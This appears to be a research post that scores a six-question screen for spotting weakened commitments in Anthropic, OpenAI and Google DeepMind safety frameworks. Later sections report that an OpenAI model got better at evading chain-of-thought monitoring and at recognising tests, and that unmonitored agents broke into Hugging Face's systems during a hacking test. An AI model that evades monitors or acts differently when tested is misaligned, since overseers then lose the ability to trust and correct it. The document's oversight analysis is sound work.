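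Reviewing improvements has some value too, because new powers can be badly drafted. A fuller review of version 3.0 might have revealed that Anthropic could meet the automated-research threshold without naming a model that triggers external review. But a developer can have someone check the drafting of new rules without treating each one as a possible weakening. The directed wording also covers two delays that the original wording doesn't, so it seems better overall.

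Four of the changes have a reference judgement. The original wording matched it on two, with one false alarm and one miss, while the directed wording matched it on all four, with three hits and one correct no. This is weak evidence that the directed wording is better, because it was tested on cases that were already known, and all three hits rely on Anthropic's own change logs.

| Change | Original wording | Directed wording | Reference judgement | Result |
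|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: Board no longer approves tests in advance | Yes | Yes | Anthropic acknowledged it | Hit on both |
| Anthropic 2.0: Officer gains duties | Yes | Unclear | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 2.0: Trust loses quarterly report | Yes | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.0: Risk Reports introduced | Yes | No | Williams and Freund welcomed them | False alarm, then correct no |
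| Anthropic 3.0: external review in some conditions | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.0: Board and Trust may hear of decisions later | No | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.0: Board and Trust must approve marginal-risk cases | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.0: no promise to notify the US government | Yes | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.2: Trust can request external review | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
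| Anthropic 3.2: Trust approves reviewers | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.2: Trust gets regular briefings | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.4: unredacted reports for at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff | Yes | Yes | Anthropic acknowledged it | Hit on both |
| Anthropic 3.4: redactions disclosed | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.4: reviewers can split a report | Yes | Unclear | None known | Not counted |
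| Anthropic 3.4: reports can be up to 30 days out of date | No | Yes | Anthropic acknowledged it | Miss, then hit |
| OpenAI 2: independent audits of tests no longer required | Yes | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| OpenAI 2: no monthly report to the Board | Yes | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| OpenAI 2: staff get summaries on request | Yes | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| OpenAI 2: results published for major deployments | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
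| Google DeepMind 2.0: corporate bodies approve response plans | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: aim to inform governments | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: response plans no longer need approval | Yes | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: unnamed bodies take over the AGI Safety Council's reviews | Yes | Unclear | None known | Not counted |
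| Google DeepMind 3.1: governance section that names no body | No | No | None specific to the change | Not counted |

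## Weakenings that a comparison of two texts does not show

The six questions all compare an old sentence with a new one, so they can miss some weakenings. A promise can weaken over several revisions, none of which looks serious on its own. An edit can take effect days before the release of a model that benefits from it. A developer can also change some other document, or leave every document unchanged while its models become more capable than the documents were written for.

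### Drift: Anthropic's promise to define the next level

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined only ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 before its models reached ASL-3, and to continue in the same way at higher levels. The company could then put off writing rules for models it couldn't yet picture and still have each set ready before it was needed.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1. It said in the change log that capability thresholds aren't naturally grouped in levels, so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. Instead, it committed to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. The note on Anthropic's website lists the new commitment among "minor updates" but doesn't mention the promise it replaced.

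The explanation is reasonable, because a model can be dangerous in biology and harmless in AI research, and a single scale of levels doesn't capture that difference well. But the new commitment is weaker. It applies when Anthropic upgrades its safeguards, which may be too late to prepare for the next level, and Anthropic could meet it by reconsidering its thresholds and leaving them all unchanged.

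In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped defining levels in advance, although ASL-3 remains as the name for a set of existing safeguards.

| Comparison | Answers for the next-level promise |
|---|---|
| 2.1 with 2.0 | No on all six questions |
| 3.0 with 2.2 | No on all six, because version 2.2 no longer had the promise |
| 3.0 with 1.0 | Yes on Force |

Anthropic once promised to have rules for the next level before it reached the current one. That promise was a duty to write rules, so it wasn't itself a safeguard, threshold, margin or test. The question about force comes closest to covering it, but version 2.1 replaced one firm commitment with another, so the loss shows up only in a comparison with version 1.0. Anthropic can now reach a new level with little more than a recommendation about what comes after.

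Reviewers of version 3.0 would have had other Force flags to look into, such as the one on security against states. But they would have been comparing the text with version 2.2, so nothing would have pointed them to a promise that had disappeared eleven months earlier.

The second scoring rule compares each text with the one it replaced, so it can miss a large weakening made in small steps. Under the nuclear guidance, a 10% rise in an accident's frequency counts as minimal, but eight such rises in a row would more than double the frequency (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

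The smallest fix is to also compare each revision with a fixed older text, such as the first version. Reviewers should record the result separately, so that they don't blame a revision for changes made in earlier ones. The same comparison would be useful for the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic has reworded several times.

Even with this repair, the answer for the next-level promise becomes yes only in February 2026, after the promise would have come due. Adding "or disappear" to the Force question ("Does a duty become an aim, depend on what others do, or disappear?") could have caught the weakening in March 2025, if a weaker replacement didn't count as keeping the duty. That wording would probably also flag some harmless edits.

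### Timing: revisions just before a release

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Version 2.2 of its framework, which narrowed the protection against insiders, had taken effect eight days earlier. The next-level promise would have come due at the activation, but version 2.1 had ended it 52 days before. Anthropic had done part of the promised work by the activation, since version 2.1 included thresholds beyond those that called for ASL-3, but it hadn't defined the ASL-4 safeguards in detail.

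OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the next day. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz remarked on how close together the two came.

With gaps this short, each company almost certainly had most of the model's test results when it finalized the text. For the model about to launch, the new text therefore lacked much of the value of a promise made in advance. Outsiders also had almost no time to object before it was in use.

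The dates don't show that either company changed its rules to release a model. Staff who are about to apply a standard for the first time will read it closely and find the parts that don't work. A company may also want its next launch to follow its latest rules.

Some revisions will also fall shortly before a release by chance. Suppose a developer releases an important model every 60 days and revises its framework at random times (both assumptions are invented). The chance that a given revision comes no more than eight days before a release is about 8/60, or 13%. Across the three developers' twelve revisions, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (52/60)¹², or about 82%. For a gap of at most one day, that chance is about 18%. So finding one eight-day gap among the twelve revisions is unsurprising, and finding a one-day gap is only mildly surprising.

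A better test is whether the old text would have led to a different result. The smallest fix is to require the developer to apply both the old and new texts to the first model it assesses after a revision, and to publish both results.

For Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to state whether its security also met the insider standard in version 2.1. If it did, the amendment made no difference to the launch. If it didn't, Anthropic needed the amendment to comply with its own policy on launch day, which a board would want to know.

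The result for o3 would probably have been the same under the old framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the model didn't reach the High threshold in any of the three categories that version 2 tracks. The old framework would also have required OpenAI to rate o3 for persuasion, but OpenAI had rated earlier models medium, which was low enough for release. OpenAI would have had to test fine-tuned versions too, and only OpenAI could have found out what those tests would have shown. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler criticized the removal of this testing requirement.

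### Other documents: which text should a screen cover?

Anthropic can change its Frontier Safety Roadmap without issuing a new version of the policy. On 2 April 2026, after it had launched its ambitious security projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects. That change seems harmless, and the answer to all six screening questions is no. But Anthropic could in the same way drop a goal it had failed to meet, and a reviewer who read only the policy would miss the change.

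Another such document is Anthropic's internal policy on reporting violations and protecting the staff who report them. In February 2026, Anthropic updated it to add reporting channels and let employees ask informally about a possible violation. Anthropic posted the update publicly on 24 March, about a month later. This update strengthened oversight, but one that closed a channel would have weakened it with as little public notice.

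Some commitments are not in any policy. Anthropic promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It kept the promise for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If it had broken the promise, a comparison of two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would not have shown that.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, chiefly California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

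The two documents overlap, and OpenAI says that together they describe its practices. But they may define catastrophic risk differently. California's law, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. Duties in the newer document can also depend on how much computation was used to train a model, unlike those in the older one.

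The newer framework covers harmful manipulation, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI had removed persuasion, and the thresholds for nuclear and radiological risks, from the Preparedness Framework thirteen months earlier. The flags on those removals are still valid, because the newer framework didn't exist at the time. But someone who reads only the Preparedness Framework today would think OpenAI has dropped these subjects, when it has partly brought them back in the newer framework.

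The law also treats the two documents differently. California requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its legal framework within 30 days. OpenAI has set itself no such deadline for the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could therefore make later changes to a duty harder to notice by moving that duty, word for word, from the legal document to the voluntary one.

The Model Spec also matters for persuasion because it now covers some of what the Preparedness Framework used to cover. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and a screen limited to the framework would miss that update.

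Screening every document that contains one of the framework's duties or goals, including any the developer has moved out of the framework, is probably enough. Screening everything a developer publishes about safety would give reviewers too much to read. The developer would keep a list of the documents to screen and treat removing one from the list as a change. For Anthropic, the list would include the Roadmap and the policy on reporting violations. It should also include promises about future models made at a launch, which are easy to lose track of.

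### Standing still: OpenAI's text meets Astra

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was almost sixteen months old when OpenAI first had to consider whether a model had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

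In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

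The framework offered little protection here. OpenAI makes safeguards during development a general requirement only for models at the Critical level, and it hadn't classified any model as Critical. The framework mostly set conditions for release, but this model did harm while OpenAI was still testing it.

Astra, a different unreleased model, then tested the rule for Critical models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
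|---|---|
| February | OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High for cybersecurity |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 August | It says it will revise the framework; its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) is on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts that run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | It designates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |

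#### Did the promise to halt apply?

OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the company's stricter security controls. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller training runs and evaluations that continued while the largest run was on hold.

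Whether this complied with the promise depends on when the promise began to apply. If it applied once OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical, the company should have halted development on 7 August unless it had already specified the safeguards. If it applied only once OpenAI designated the model Critical, it never required a halt, because the company announced the designation and the adequate safeguards together, 25 days later. The second reading fits the text better, but it makes OpenAI's firmest promise easy to keep, since the company decides when to make the designation.

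OpenAI did hold back a good deal. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and it estimated that its new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

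The evidence that Astra had reached Critical was strong. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. On the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That leaves about one request in twelve for the classifiers and other layers to stop, and the framework sets no figure for what is enough.

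OpenAI described the safeguards for its first Critical model in a blog post, with more detail to come in the model's system card. It didn't need to edit the framework to do this, so a reviewer had no two versions to compare for the most important decision OpenAI had yet made under version 2.

A developer that leaves safeguards undefined and promises to halt has to write the rules later, under the pressure of a coming launch. The argument for waiting is that nobody in April 2025 knew much about a model like Astra, so rules written then might have been poor.

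Anthropic's old promise to define the next level's safeguards in advance would have dealt with this. Had OpenAI made the same promise, it would have had to define its Critical safeguards for cybersecurity by February 2026, about six months before it needed them. Those safeguards might still have needed changes in August, but reviewers could have compared the new version with the earlier one.

#### Safeguards that age

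A safeguard can also weaken while its description stays the same. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In November, the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought OpenAI had no apparent plan to fix the monitoring problem and expected that the monitoring would soon have little value where it matters most.

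A developer can also cut the staff who run a framework's tests without changing the framework's text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

#### The rewrite

In August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. It planned to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It also said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its practices. It isn't clear whether that framework will be the new Preparedness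 Framework or a separate document.

As of early December, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewrite, so there is no new text to score. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses version 2's categories and its High and Critical levels. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the next day, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and may preview what the new framework will cover.

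When the text appears, the promise to halt will need close attention. OpenAI now has safeguards it considers sufficient for a model at Critical in cybersecurity, so it could reasonably replace the promise there with specific requirements. That reason doesn't apply to biology or AI self-improvement, where no OpenAI model has reached Critical yet, though GPT-6.2 Astra is already at High in both.

#### Treating no change as a change

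Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, if an operator finds that part of a nuclear plant differs from its description in the safety report and decides to leave it that way, that decision counts as a change and goes through the usual screening.

A safety framework could similarly require the developer to revise the text or record a decision to leave it unchanged when a model first reaches a threshold, when a serious incident occurs, or when a year passes without either. Reviewers would then apply the six questions to that decision, comparing how the text works now with how it worked when the developer adopted it.

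OpenAI would have faced its first such decision on cybersecurity in February 2026. The answer to the Margin question would probably have been yes, because OpenAI's models were now closer to Critical and it still had no safeguards defined for that level. The Hugging Face incident would have triggered another review. The answer to the Detection question would then likely have been yes, because the text didn't require monitoring where the harm occurred.

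### The scores

Anthropic's dropping of its next-level promise counts as a miss for the full set of questions, even as reworded, because Anthropic acknowledged that it had dropped the commitment. The decision to leave OpenAI's text unchanged is not counted, because the scoring rules cover only changes to a text. OpenAI admitted that the framework needed to go further, but it hadn't loosened a duty. The timing repair adds no rows, since the six questions had already flagged both revisions.

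| Change or decision | Six questions alone | With the repair | Reference judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1: next-level promise ends | No on all six | Yes on Force, but only once version 3.0 is compared with 1.0 | Anthropic acknowledged it | Miss |
| Anthropic, March 2026: more channels for reporting violations | Not screened | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic, April 2026: completed Roadmap goals replaced | Not screened | No | None known | Not counted |
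| OpenAI, May 2026: Frontier Governance Framework added | Not screened | No | None known | Not counted |
| OpenAI, February 2026: Critical safeguards left undefined after a model reaches High | Nothing to compare | Yes on Margin | OpenAI later said it needed to go beyond the framework | Outside the count |

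## How well the questions sorted the changes

The earlier tables score 65 changes from the twelve revisions, and Williams and Freund describe one more that belongs with those. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic didn't explain why. The answer to the Triggers question is yes, but Williams and Freund don't criticize the removal, so there is no reference judgement to compare that answer with.

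Three of the earlier scores also need correcting. In its change log for version 2.0, Anthropic says it removed the ASL-2 commitment to protect against scaled attacks and distillation because models at that level had not yet reached a harmful threshold. The Safeguards answer therefore changes from "unclear" to "yes" and counts as a hit. Anthropic also says there that it replaced the 1% rule with more general requirements, so the Detection flag on that change is a hit too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new Tracked Capability Levels good practice, so the "no" for the weapons level is correct.

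After these corrections, 22 of the 66 changes have a reference judgement. Seventeen of them deserved review, and outside assessors welcomed the other five.

### The combined grid

The grid shows all six answers for those 22 changes, using the reworded versions of the Safeguards, Margin and Oversight questions. A dash means no and a question mark means unclear. An asterisk marks an answer that would have differed under the original wording.

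| Change | Safeguards | Triggers | Margin | Detection | Force | Oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: ASL-3 controls become outcomes | Yes* | – | – | – | Yes | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 2.0: ASL-2 no longer covers scaled abuse | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 2.0: autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 2.0: 6-fold buffer removed | – | – | Yes* | – | – | – | Hit |
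| Anthropic 2.0: testing interval doubles | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 2.0: 1% rule dropped | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 2.0: Board stops approving tests | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Hit |
| Anthropic 2.1: next-level promise ends | – | – | – | – | – | – | Miss |
| OpenAI 2: "sufficiently minimize" replaces the risk ceiling | Yes* | – | – | ? | – | – | Hit |
| OpenAI 2: persuasion no longer tracked | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Hit |
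| OpenAI 2: no general duty to test fine-tuned models | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 2.2: more insiders excluded | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 3.0: general promise depends on rivals | ? | – | – | – | Yes | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 3.0: security against states only recommended | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | Hit |
| Anthropic 3.0: Risk Reports | – | – | – | – | – | –* | Correct no |
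| Anthropic 3.0: Roadmap | – | – | – | – | – | – | Correct no |
| Anthropic 3.0: effort to match rivals' better safeguards | – | – | – | – | – | – | Correct no |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: security level 2+ | – | – | – | – | – | – | Correct no |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: Tracked Capability Level for weapons | – | – | – | – | – | – | Correct no |
| Anthropic 3.4: progress must double the fastest earlier rate | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Hit |
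| Anthropic 3.4: full reports for at least 200 employees | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Hit |
| Anthropic 3.4: reports up to 30 days out of date | – | – | – | – | – | Yes* | Hit |

The next table gives the results for each question. The last column counts the hits that only that question flagged.

| Question | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Share of flags that were right | Caught alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
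| Safeguards | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Triggers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Margin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Detection | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Force | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| Oversight | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| All six | 16 | 1 | 0 | 94% | 100% | – |

The hits for the separate questions add up to 18 because two changes were hits for both Safeguards and Force. Two yeses in the grid, Triggers on the 1% rule and Detection on persuasion, don't count for their own question because the evidence was about something else.

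The questions' original wording did worse. With it, Safeguards would have had three hits and two misses, Margin just one miss, and Oversight two hits, one miss and one false alarm. The full set would have had 13 hits, four misses and one false alarm. Its hit rate would have been 76%, and 93% of its flags would have been right.

Each question flagged at least one change that the others missed. Two pairs of questions overlap. Safeguards and Force both flag a change when a developer still describes a measure but no longer has to take it. Triggers and Detection both flag a change when the framework's definitions no longer cover a danger, since the developer then has less reason to test for it.

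The reworded Safeguards question would overlap more if a scorer took it literally. It covers any "specific control, limit or pass mark", and a three-month testing interval is a limit. The question should specify that "limit" means a limit on safeguards.

The rates are a poor guide to how much work the questions would save. Of the 66 changes, 38 got a yes and eight got an unclear answer, so 46, or 70%, would have gone to fuller review in live use. The real share would be lower, because the list leaves out typo fixes and most small edits, which a reviewer could pass in seconds. But the 44 changes outside the grid were scored only on the questions they fit best, and scoring them on every question could add some flags.

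### Three rules for raising a flag

So far, one yes has been enough to flag a change. A reviewer could instead require two yeses, or send a whole revision to review if any change in it gets a yes. The table compares these rules on the 22 changes, with a rule that flags everything as a baseline.

| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
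| One yes | 16 | 1 | 0 | 94% | 100% |
| Two yeses | 4 | 13 | 0 | 24% | 100% |
| Whole revision | 16 | 1 | 5 | 94% | 76% |
| Flag everything | 17 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 77% |

Requiring two yeses before reviewing a change works badly because most changes fit only one question, as the questions were designed to do. Under that rule, reviewers would have skipped both the insider footnote and the loss of Anthropic's general promise. One yes should be enough for a review, though two might be a reasonable sign that a change should be reviewed first.

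The whole-revision rule does little to sort the changes. It flags nine of the twelve revisions, including all five that began a new numbered version, and those nine contain 59 of the 66 changes. A reviewer who flagged everything would be right about as often. The rule passes only Anthropic's 2.1, 3.1 and 3.2, and if unclear answers count toward a flag, as they should in live use, it passes only 3.2.

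This rule has one advantage. If unclear answers count, version 2.1 would have gone to review because of its split AI research threshold, and a reviewer reading the whole text might have noticed that the next-level promise was gone. A good compromise would be to flag single changes but give the reviewer the full text of both versions.

### Developers' own labels

Developers describe some of their changes as minor, as clarifications or as added detail. A reader could use these existing labels as a screening test and skip the changes that have them.

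With that test, a reader would have caught 12 of the 17 changes that deserved review, compared with 16 using the six questions. Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" and version 2.1 "minor updates", so the reader would have skipped the insider footnote and the lost next-level promise. The change log lists the removal of protection against scaled abuse under a heading that begins with "Clarified". The other two missed changes were OpenAI's. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company is "now adding more detail" about how it will design strong safeguards, which is true, but the same revision removed the pass mark that those safeguards had to meet. OpenAI described its new approach to drawing out capabilities in similar terms while it dropped the general duty to test fine-tuned models.

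The label on Anthropic's version 3.1 is harder to judge. In the change log, Anthropic describes the revision as "mostly clarificatory", with "some substantive changes". The revision clarified what doubling the rate of progress meant, but it also introduced a new baseline in the same definition, which was not a clarification. A reader who trusted the label would have skipped both. The answer to the Triggers question was "unclear", which would have sent the change to review.

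These labels need not reflect bad faith. A label usually covers a whole revision or a bundle of edits, and its author may have the largest or most typical edit in mind. Anthropic's August Risk Report handles this better, with separate headings for its two revised thresholds, its coverage dates, its redactions and its changes to governance, and no heading that describes a change as large or small. The headings seem to cover all three of the changes in version 3.4 that deserved review. But Anthropic published the report after those changes had taken effect, so readers couldn't have used it to screen them.

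### Tests in law and in OpenAI's governance framework

#### California's "material modification"

California approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the rule on revisions, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer that "makes a material modification to its frontier AI framework" has 30 days to "clearly and conspicuously publish the modified frontier AI framework" and "a justification for that modification".

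The section doesn't define "material" or refer to any guidance on it, so the developer makes the first judgement. This matters for changes like the insider footnote, because a company that considers an edit minor will probably also consider it immaterial, and the legal test could then reproduce the developer's label.

Two other provisions in the section could help. One requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches updates to the framework, including any criteria that trigger them. The other bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a badly misleading description of a revision. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

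Six of the twelve revisions came before the law took effect. Five of the other six are from Anthropic, which meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the rule probably didn't apply to those five either. That leaves version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have a separate compliance document, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If this framework is also its legal one, the higher security level and the new capability levels would presumably be material changes, since improvements count as well as losses.

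A similar test for the voluntary frameworks would certainly have flagged Anthropic's decision to end its general promise in version 3.0. But Anthropic published a justification for that rewrite anyway. The 30-day period also starts when a framework is modified, so the law gives outsiders an explanation after the change but no chance to object before it.

#### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rules behind the code have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

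The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on safety frameworks. Under Measure 1.3, a developer that signs the code must include a change log with every update, saying how and why the framework changed and giving a version number and date. The measure has no exception for small changes, which avoids the argument over what is "material" but leaves the changes unsorted. It would have picked out every revision of a framework it covered. That would do little to narrow the work, as the 59 changes under the whole-revision rule show.

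Other parts of the code address weaknesses that the six questions miss. Developers must assess the framework if they have good reason to doubt that it is adequate, even when nobody has proposed a change. This rule could have prompted a review of OpenAI's framework after the Hugging Face break-in, if that had been the company's framework under the code. Measure 1.1 requires a framework to outline the safeguards a developer would need at each level of risk. It also calls for estimates of when the developer will first have a model beyond the highest level it has reached. Anthropic's old next-level promise served much the same purpose, so in 2025 the code partly restored what version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework had removed a few months earlier.

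The code also requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. This requirement is in the passage about creating a framework. If it also applied to revisions, OpenAI's revision one day before o3 and Anthropic's revision eight days before Claude Opus 4 would both have been too late.

#### OpenAI's change-management rules

OpenAI has its own procedure for updating the Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses for its legal duties. Those who can propose an update include the general counsel, the heads of preparedness and security, and the Safety Advisory Group. The legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight". OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons for them in a change log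 within 30 days.

OpenAI's test is the closest of the existing ones to a nuclear-style screen, because the answer determines who looks at a change. But OpenAI doesn't define "material" here either. It also doesn't promise that the boards will see an update before it takes effect, or require their approval. It promises a change log only for material updates, whereas the EU code requires one for all updates. The published document only summarizes OpenAI's framework under the code, so a fuller log may exist elsewhere.

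The procedure doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework, so it would not have picked out any of the thirteen OpenAI changes scored here. If OpenAI had applied it to version 2 in April 2025, the decision to stop tracking persuasion would almost certainly have reached the boards. The weaker rule on fine-tuned models might not have reached them, since OpenAI left it out of its own list of changes.

| Test | What sets it off | What it would have picked out |
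|---|---|---|
| Developers' labels | A change not called minor, a clarification or added detail | 12 of the 17 changes that deserved review |
| California's SB 53 | A material modification of the legal framework | Probably only Google DeepMind 3.1 |
| EU code, Measure 1.3 | Any update of a framework under the code | At most Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1, each as a whole |
| OpenAI's governance framework | A material update to that framework | None of the 66 changes |

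### Assessors who disagree

The rates depend on assessors' opinions, which can differ or change. The best example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, about which Williams and Freund changed their minds. They also say that the loss of the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, and that people disagree about how strong the promise had been.

Here their specific criticisms count as support for a flag, even though their overall view was fairly positive. If their overall view counted instead, the two hits in version 3.0 would become false alarms. The hit rate would fall only from 94% to 93%, but the share of flags that were right would fall from 100% to 88%.

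Opinions on version 2 of OpenAI's framework also varied, from praise for its structure to objections to particular omissions. These opinions concern different parts of the text, so they don't contradict each other. They show that asking whether a whole revision was good would have given a less clear reference than asking about each change.

What counts as criticism is also debatable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and the new level for stealthy models vague. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's external review applies only in narrow conditions. All three complaints are about improvements that don't go far enough, and the scores above exclude them because the questions are designed to detect losses. Counting badly drafted improvements as changes that also deserve review would add three misses and lower the hit rate to 80%.

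The assessors aren't very independent of one another either. All five correct "no" answers rest on two posts by people at GovAI, who thanked some of the same colleagues for comments. No Google DeepMind change has a reference judgement that it deserved review, so the results don't show whether the questions can catch a weakening in that company's framework.

For nine of the 17 changes that deserved review, the only evidence is Anthropic's own account. This makes the test partly circular, because a scorer can read the company's stated reasons before answering. When Anthropic writes that it no longer does something, the scorer's answer and the reference judgement can both rest on that sentence. The other eight changes drew criticism from outsiders. The reworded questions flagged all eight, and the original questions flagged seven.

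### Hindsight and a partial check

The risk of fitting the questions to known cases is plainest for the three that changed after their original wording failed on particular revisions.

One partial check is to treat the revisions up to May 2025 as the cases that shaped the questions and the later ones as the test. The early group is Anthropic's versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0.

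| Wording and period | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, up to May 2025 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 92% | 100% |
| Reworded, after May 2025 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Original, up to May 2025 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Original, after May 2025 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

The perfect score for the reworded questions after May 2025 is misleading because the evidence for the new Oversight wording came from Risk Reports and the 30-day rule, which are both in the later group. The new wordings for Safeguards and Margin came from early cases, so testing them on later ones is fair. With the original Oversight question and the new versions of the other two, the later result is four hits, one miss and one false alarm. Both rates are then 80%, which is probably the fairest estimate available.

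The hit rate is also very uncertain. Four hits out of five give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99% for the true rate. Even that range assumes the cases are independent, but all five of the later changes that deserved review are Anthropic's and come from only two revisions. The early group provides no test for false alarms, because no assessor clearly welcomed any of its changes.

Splitting the cases by date doesn't remove hindsight, because the questions, the boundaries between them and the choice of changes all date from after the last revision. A cleaner test needs a text that nobody has seen yet, such as OpenAI's planned rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Scorers would have to fix the wording of the questions now and publish their answers before reading anyone else's reaction to the rewrite.
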